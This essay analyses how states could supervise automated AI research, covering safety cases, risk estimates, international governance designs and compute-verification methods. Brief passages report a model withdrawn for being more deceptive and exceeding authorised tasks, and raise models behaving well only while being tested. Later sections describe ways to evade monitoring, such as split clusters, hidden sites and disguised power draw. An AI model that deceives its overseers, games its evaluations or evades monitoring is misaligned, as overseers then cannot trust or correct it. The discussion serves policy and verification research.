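A more practical test is whether a developer can make a good safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, the developer might claim that a model cannot escape its test environment, divide this into narrower claims about the software and the network, and give evidence for each. Reviewers can then challenge a specific step, which is easier than disputing a single overall probability.

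*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so even with a safety case, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity.

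Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan for pausing the affected runs.

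The dissenting report is a sensible defence against the hidden errors that make very low estimates unreliable. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. This is a large omission for a recursion, because the AIs would do their research while in internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, does cover internal use, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

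Outsiders have some access too. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they do not get the employee-level access Altman promised.

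Developers can also act on a bad test result without agreeing on a probability. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* attributes the decision to tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the task users had authorised. Where AI systems build their own successors, supervisors could similarly reject any successor that does worse on such tests than the system that built it. This would stop deterioration that shows up in the tests, but a model that recognised them might behave well only while taking them.

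### What experts estimate

Because tests leave so much uncertain, supervisors would have to rely partly on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at all tasks, while most gave a lower chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

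These figures refer to different events. Extinction is narrower than catastrophe, and war or misuse could cause a catastrophe while people still controlled their machines. The survey question assumed that the powerful AI already existed. None of the figures refers specifically to a slow, supervised recursion, which ought to be safer than a race. The figures from 2023 also predate much of the recent progress in automating research.

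Even so, better definitions are unlikely to close the gap with Compton's figure. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks careful supervision would cut it a thousandfold still arrives at one in 10,000. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. That is a strong argument against the level of risk that rivals might tolerate, but it doesn't settle whether one in 10,000 would be low enough.

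### The cost of waiting

This comparison has so far ignored the harm that could come from not building superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) objects that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure, and that other dangers to civilisation continue in the meantime. Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

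His simplest model counts only the life expectancy of people alive today. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

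(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the lower risk outweighs the loss from deaths during that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, while one person in 40 dies annually. The best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still roughly 19%.

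In most of the cases Bostrom works through, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means waiting achieves little. Giving less weight to distant years lengthens the best delay in the basic model, as does reluctance to gamble with the life one already has. The best delay is shorter if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer.

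A more detailed version assumes that safety work speeds up once AGI-level systems exist, because researchers can study them directly. Safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slows. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and pause before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, even though his tests cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

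This supports part of the proposal, since a gate that opens when the evidence is good resembles Bostrom's best plan. It also shows that the rest of the proposal could lead to deaths through delay. A gate that allowed one doubling of software efficiency every 15 months would take 25 years to reach 20 doublings. At today's rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in that time, though superintelligence could not have saved all of them. Fewer would die if less advanced AI improved medicine in the meantime. Bostrom expects clinical trials to delay such gains but agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait.

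The case for haste is much weaker if future people count. Bostrom explains in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the perspective that counts them, though it would matter for deciding what is best all things considered. He cites his 2003 work, which found that even very long delays can be best from this perspective if they reduce existential risk. If humanity could otherwise expect to last a million years and every year counts equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10,000 years of delay.

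It also matters that states can't undo a loss of control, whereas if they wait too long, they can still go ahead later, although people will have died in the meantime. In Bostrom's simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, because the expected years of life are equal. Anyone who thinks the first is worse, because it would probably end humanity, cares about more than the lifespans of people alive today.

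The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a little harsh on Bostrom's paper, which often recommends a pause just before deployment. But the paper justifies double-digit risks as public policy only if governments give future generations no weight. Its argument is strongest against waiting for proof that the risk is as low as three in a million, since such proof may never come.

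### States with different tolerances

States with the same evidence might still disagree about how much risk to accept. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, and governments may differ for similar reasons, even without rivalry. Suppose the estimated risk is 5%, and three states would accept at most 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The first two hold back but the third goes ahead, so all three bear the 5% risk, and the most cautious state has gained nothing by waiting except perhaps some time.

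Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

Spreading better safety techniques may not reduce the overall risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. If a new technique cuts the risk from 15% to 8%, for instance, a state that would accept up to 10% goes ahead instead of holding back, and everyone's risk rises from zero to 8%.

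A single limit that binds every state would prevent this, whichever institution applied it. But agreeing on the limit would not be enough if each state made its own estimate of the risk. Suppose five states all accept a limit of 1%, the true risk is 5%, and each state has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly estimating it at below 1%. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is then 41%. The states would also need to agree on how to estimate the risk, and to let the work proceed only when an assessment they all accept is below the limit.

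## Which institution would supervise, and who could stop it

When several states supervise a recursion, their supervisors need four powers to enforce a limit on risk. They must be able to inspect the work by entering laboratories and data centres and reading the records, approve each new generation before anyone builds it, halt work already under way, and punish a state that ignores them, or at least get others to do so. Without inspection, they would have to rely on the applicant's own account when deciding whether to approve a new generation. If they could inspect the work but not halt it, they could do little more than warn others.

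Existing international bodies mostly exchange information, give scientific advice and develop common standards. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise the evidence each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet annually to compare policies. The resolution limits both to non-military AI, bars the panel from prescribing policy, and gives neither body the power to enter a laboratory.

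The international network of government AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, not including China. It compares ways of testing models and runs joint tests. The network has no right of access, so each institute sees only what its national law or agreements with developers allow. States could build on these bodies. The panel could help them agree on how to estimate risk, and the institutes employ many of the people an inspectorate would want to hire.

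### A hard case

Suppose a laboratory in a member state applies to start the next generation of a recursion. Some official assessors put the risk below the agreed limit and others put it above. One state objects, and another suspects that the applicant has a hidden data centre. The assessors could easily disagree like this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

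The outcome depends on who owns the computing power, who holds the model weights and who has a vote. Proposals differ on all three.

| Design | Owns the compute | Holds the weights | Votes | Can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint project | The project | The project | Member states | A majority of members, or the host state |
| National projects under inspection | Companies or governments | Companies or governments | The agency's board, on compliance | The home state |
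| Two powers monitoring each other | Each power and its companies | Each power and its companies | Both powers must consent | Either power |
| Shareholding consortium | The consortium | The founders, in encrypted parts | States, by share | The largest shareholder or a group of founders |
| Companies with foreign shareholders | The companies | The companies | Shareholders | The host government |
| Ban with a supervised exit | Present owners, at monitored sites | Present owners | The United States and China | Either of them, or any member by force |

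### One joint project

The oldest model is the Baruch Plan of June 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American study behind the plan, had argued that inspection alone would fail because the same materials and plants serve peaceful and military purposes. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, any plant outside its control would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. The plan would also have ended the great powers' veto over punishment for violations.

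The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted states to ban and destroy existing bombs first. It also insisted on keeping its veto, since the United States and its friends held most of the votes in the UN. And it did not want to admit inspectors to a closed country that was building its own bomb. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

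Historians disagree about whether any version could have succeeded. A joint AI project would face the same problem of sequence, because the leading state would want to keep its lead until the controls worked, and the controls would work only once the other states had opened their laboratories. The great power that most expects to be outvoted would also give up the most if the veto were abolished.

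More recent proposals are often called "CERN for AI". The comparison with the European physics laboratory is poor in some respects, because CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, whereas a laboratory building superintelligence would have to guard its results closely. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a closed version called MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* also describes a single AGI under one agency, but with backing from the UN, governments, private companies and the engineers' association IEEE, so companies would help run the body that supervises their field.

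In the hard case, where the assessors disagree, the joint project's board would vote, perhaps within days, and the objecting state would have one vote among many. A hidden data centre would be plainly illegal, as under Baruch's plan, but the project would need its members' police or armed forces to close it. The host state's forces would also control the project's own site, so the host could stop the work or seize it.

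### National projects under inspection

In a less ambitious design, companies or governments keep their laboratories and admit inspectors from an international agency. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

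Its other powers are much weaker. The IAEA does not license reactors; national regulators do. It can ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it cannot force its way in. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can cut off its technical help and recommend that the member states suspend its rights, which takes a two-thirds vote. The board can also report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block further action. Those five are also the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not oblige them to accept inspections. An AI agency on the same lines could exempt the United States and China, which have most of the laboratories it would need to inspect.

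In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after member states supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and thirteen years later it tested a bomb. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran more than four years after its secret nuclear sites were exposed in 2002. If AI software efficiency continued to triple each year, it would improve more than eightyfold in that time.

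In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about inspection. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the economy, and that inspection has succeeded under such conditions in the past. This may be true of a secret military programme, but it fits today's leading developers less well, because they sell AI to millions of customers and use related models for their own research.

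If the agency had only the IAEA's powers, the home state would decide the hard case. Provided it broke no agreed limit, that state could start the next generation the same day, even though the assessors were divided and there was an objection. The agency would ask about the suspected site and might wait years for access. An "IAEA for AI" could supervise a recursion only if it could also license new generations, a power the IAEA does not have over reactors.

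### Two powers monitoring each other

The United States and China could also inspect each other without an agency. The Soviet Union and the United States did this under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, and under the later START treaties on nuclear arsenals. Each side sent its own inspectors and drew its own conclusions, so neither had to trust an international agency's staff.

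Scher and colleagues discuss three ways to add a power to halt. Each of the two countries could build switches into its AI data centres that let the other permanently disable the chips there. They could put locks in new chips so that the chips would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences. Or they could move important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if one side withdrew.

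The licences seem best suited to a slow recursion. If the two sides disagree, the chips stop but remain intact, and the sides can resume once they have settled the dispute. A permanent switch would do such lasting harm that a state might hesitate to use it when it had real but uncertain grounds for concern. The switch would also be a tempting weapon in a military crisis, and a hacker who gained control of it could do enormous damage.

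In the hard case, each power would be advised by its own assessors, and either could refuse the next licence within hours. An objection from Britain or India would count only if one of the two powers took it up. A switch or lock on chips would not stop a hidden site, because anyone building the site would look for chips without one. A state that suspected a hidden site would have to rely on its spies and whatever inspections the two powers had agreed.

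### A consortium of shareholders

Shareholding gives more states a vote without giving them equal votes. The main precedent is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Members invested capital, paid to use the system and shared the returns. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites Intelsat as evidence that states can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology.

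Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. But 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could only delay them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

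American influence over Intelsat then weakened, as the founders had expected. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and the American company that had managed the satellites lost that role by 1979. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors had taken some of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the US government's interest in it.

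Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a tentative design for an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and 23% would be for sale to other states and to companies, though companies would have no vote.

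Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four of the nine founders together. If every share carried a vote, the founders would have 67% of the votes, so they would need almost all of those votes to pass a major decision without votes from others.

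Forethought's examples of major decisions include the AI's basic goals, the release of model weights and deployment, but not the start of a new training run. Unless the members added it, the United States could approve the run in the hard case on the day of the request, even if the assessors and its allies objected. The allies could still resist in two ways. Every founder would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could decrypt without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. A state with a hidden site would be excluded from AI-related trade.

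This project is designed to pause at dangerous moments rather than to go slowly throughout. To get far enough ahead of competitors to pause, it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Its permanent rules might not come until five years after AGI is developed or 2045, whichever is sooner. The United States lost power when Intelsat was renegotiated, but other countries could still develop their own satellites then. A country that already controlled most of an AGI project might have much less reason to give anything up.

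*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping development in private companies. Governments would encourage wide foreign shareholding, protect investors against expropriation, strengthen corporate governance and set rules for responsible development, with further international agreements where feasible. Bostrom considers this very imperfect but more practical than an international consortium, especially if AGI arrives soon. The proposal would spread the profits and might make foreign states less hostile to the project.

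But it would give those states little power to stop anything. In the hard case, the company would apply to its home government, whose regulators would decide at their own speed. A foreign state could complain as a shareholder or sell its shares, but it would need a separate treaty to have the hidden site inspected. Shareholders also lose money when work stops, so they may be poor judges of whether it should stop.

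### A ban with a supervised exit

By contrast, a November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop development toward superintelligence and allow it to resume only when conditions are much safer. They present its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

Training a new model may use at most 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model at most 10^23. The 10^24 limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 already used about three times as much. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests could receive exemptions.

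To make these limits enforceable, states would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI models. The agreement would also place chip factories under monitoring and largely cut off sales to countries outside it.

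More unusually, the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites to avoid detection, and on more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. An international technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, and each would need a national agency to enforce the rules. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

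Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because better methods would make any ceiling on computing power obsolete. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, produced roughly two years of progress at once. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so the restriction would fall on a fairly small group.

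The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which would act only by consensus. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they would appoint its director-general, whom they could also recall. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the ceilings or research limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other states would be parties to the agreement without a vote on the council, unless the council expanded.

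Enforcement starts with a complaint, which the suspected state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The council can then order an inspection, impose more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the state to surrender chips. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a serious violation may sabotage or seize AI hardware, or attack it militarily. That party must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and it may not annex territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. A state that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice and give up or disable its large AI clusters before it leaves.

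The draft is less precise about how the ban would end. Restrictions might end once researchers had spent years solving problems in keeping AI aligned with human goals and agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. States would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft sets no test for any of these conditions. Since amendments need the council's consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

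This exit includes a globally monitored project, so it looks rather like the path that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. But the plans differ in what states may do before then. While people worked on making superintelligence safe, the ban would keep AIs from doing the research that leads to it.

While the ban is in force, the laboratory may not start the next generation, even if all the assessors think it is safe. The council would first have to grant an exemption, raise the ceiling or amend the agreement, and either member could refuse.

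The suspected site is harder to deal with. The process allows five days for an explanation, and the host must give access within 24 hours once the council orders an inspection. That makes about six days, plus however long the council takes to decide. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 2,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in that time. Inspectors might then arrive after someone had finished the model and copied its weights elsewhere.

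The voting rule also has a gap, because an inspection needs the council's consensus and the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No state has been eager to use this procedure, but its rule would suit an AI agreement better. The draft AI agreement partly compensates by supporting independent intelligence work and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

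### Concentrated power

Critics of a joint project object most to the power it would hold. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain.

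Supporters of international control reply that the alternatives are worse. Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence, leaving one to ten people in control of it. Forethought argues that members of a coalition would each demand safeguards because they feared the others, making a dictatorship less likely than if one country acted alone.

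These replies are plausible, but they don't show that the members would restrain one another after the project had succeeded. Switches and divided keys protect against one state seizing the data centres, but not against the founders agreeing to exclude the rest of the world. This objection counts in favour of leaving superintelligence unbuilt until states have settled who would govern it. It doesn't clearly favour national projects, because although they spread power more widely, each is another chance to lose control.

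### Vetoes and delay

A veto's effect depends on what happens when the supervisors can't reach a decision. A deadlock blocks work that needs approval to begin, but it lets work already under way continue if halting it requires a vote. A body with many vetoes can therefore be too strict about starting work and too lax about stopping it.

A simple model shows the trade-off in choosing how many states can order a halt. Suppose each state, judging independently, recognises a dangerous step 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time.

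| Votes needed to halt | Dangerous steps halted | Safe steps halted |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two states | 84% | 19% |
| Both of two states | 36% | 1% |
| Any one of nine states | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| Any three of nine states | 97% | 5% |
| Any five of nine states | 73% | 0.1% |

Three votes out of nine would be a good compromise on these numbers. But real states share evidence and advisers, so they would make the same mistakes more often than in the model. They might also object to hold back a rival. Intelsat's 60-day rule suggests a partial remedy: any one state could impose a short halt but would need two others to extend it. For a recursion, the halt would have to last long enough to examine the evidence, with work stopped throughout.

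### Secrets and dependent inspectors

Supervisors can learn things that a laboratory or an army has good reason to hide. A joint project carries the greatest risk of leaks because staff from many countries would need to know how the technology works. Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make security harder. Inspectors need to know less, since they only have to establish whether a laboratory is following the rules.

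Under the precautions Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and a log would record what they looked at. But the technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian developer would therefore give information about its training methods to its two strongest competitors. For countries like France and India to join willingly, an agreement would probably have to limit what the inspectors pass on.

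It is also hard to keep inspectors independent, because they rely on the states they inspect for visas, access, information and money. In the November 2025 draft, the council's members would fund the technical body, and a state facing a special inspection would have to approve the inspectors. Inspectors can also depend too much on a state that helps them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government, and the reports badly damaged the inspectors' claim to be impartial.

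Permanent access and funding fixed years in advance would reduce this dependence. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, stations two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, so they do not have to request entry for each inspection. To supervise a recursion, inspectors would also need AI systems to read the work of thousands of automated researchers, and they could not safely borrow those systems from the laboratory they were inspecting.

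## What inspectors could detect

The supervisors of a slow recursion would limit the compute used for automated research, so their inspectors would have to measure that use. This is harder than spotting one large training run, because the experiments are often small and easy to move. To inspectors monitoring the chips, an agent searching for a better training algorithm seems much like one repairing a bank's software. The most valuable result may be an idea that fits in a few pages, which an employee could memorise and leave with.

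*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task in two. Inspectors have to confirm, first, that the declared uses of AI chips are what the operators claim and comply with the rules, and second, that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out a small group of agents testing ideas on a few hundred.

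### Counting chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement that gives every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and requires states to report where each one is. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. A chip anywhere else would be a violation, whatever it was computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and sorts them by whether they require nothing from the inspected state, access for inspectors, or an agreement about hardware. The methods are meant to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, so they suit a cap on training better than a limit on research.

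A register would work best for new chips, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those factories could follow each chip to a declared data centre.

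Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's published list of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

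Records of chip sales exist, but there is no international register of chips. If there were, a state could cheat by reporting working chips as broken, so Hendrycks and colleagues want inspectors to witness the disposal of broken chips. A state could also leave out chips it bought before the register began.

### Looking for hidden sites

Satellites can find a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes, measuring each by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance.

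| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Chance of spotting it from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | Very poor |

A site for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. An image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. This is weak evidence for a precise detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres seems true only of large ones that nobody has tried to conceal.

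Electricity records can also narrow a search, but they can't show that a site is used for AI, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night, just as data centres do. Inspectors would also need the local utility to hand over the records.

A determined state could build a data center underground, with its own power supply, and pass the excavation off as mining. It could even build one under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site for 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible but so slow and expensive that it would make sense only for concealment. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the construction than the finished site. Underground sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once built, but they are easier to maintain and their construction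 is easier to hide.

Splitting up the chips may be easier than burying them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires states to register groups with more computing power than 16 H100s, so someone could divide 100,000 H100s into 6,250 groups of 16 and register none. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft does not adequately address training that is spread across sites in this way. Automated research may be even easier to spread, because each group can run its own agents. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and the weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 0.7 terabytes, so one group could run a model of that size by itself.

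### Watching declared sites

Inspecting known data centres needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use could confirm that nobody had removed the chips. They couldn't show what the chips were doing, since a rack looks the same whether it is used to serve customers or to design the next model. The strictest audits would add surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Miles Brundage and colleagues, who define this level of audit, consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

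Chips could also report their own location. Hendrycks and colleagues propose firmware that would locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several landmarks. This would show that a chip had left the country, but probably not that it had moved to a hidden site across town. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could also fake its location. Other firmware could enforce renewable licences or let a chip connect only to approved chips. It could also block training and allow only inference, the running of finished models, but automated researchers are finished models and so could still run.

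Chips such as the H100 already have security features that engineers could adapt. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that the tamper-resistant monitoring inspectors would need does not yet exist. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the firmware to reduce smuggling and do not expect perfect security. A government with its own chip laboratories is a much stronger opponent than a smuggler, and it might suspect that the supplier had built in a back door. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips.

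### What sensors have detected so far

A sensor outside the chip avoids some of these problems because the inspectors can own and guard it. Researchers tested several prototypes in 2026 and got encouraging results, though under fairly favorable conditions.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamp around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 to record its current during permitted work, which consisted of idling and inference. He fitted a statistical model to these recordings and used it to flag anything that looked different. On a separate day of recordings, the model caught all 188 episodes in which someone might have slipped training between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

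The method needs honest recordings of permitted work but no examples of cheating. Inspectors make one set of recordings to fit the model and another to decide how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute second set made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. It still raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had failed. They would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with work that closely resembles the cheating they fear.

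Two earlier prototypes instead learned to recognise training from examples. According to Kimpson, they were 97% and 98% accurate, but detection fell to as little as 48% and 43% when operators disguised a training method that changes only a small set of added weights. Kimpson did not test that disguise. His experiment also used one chip and a tiny model, while frontier training uses many thousands of chips.

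A simpler meter that measures a whole data centre's power use might be enough to detect training. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results, usually about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also made training use roughly two to four times as much compute. The power data came from a simulation, so the method still needs testing on a real data centre.

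Power use is a much poorer guide to the amount of computing, because some operations use far more energy than others. An operator can declare energy-intensive operations, perform them with less energy than expected and use the difference for secret work. In the first of the three researchers' two papers, measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that an operator could hide at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity from someone who sees only the power meter. Giving inspectors more information, including the chance to repeat the declared work, lowered the worst-case limit to 5.9%.

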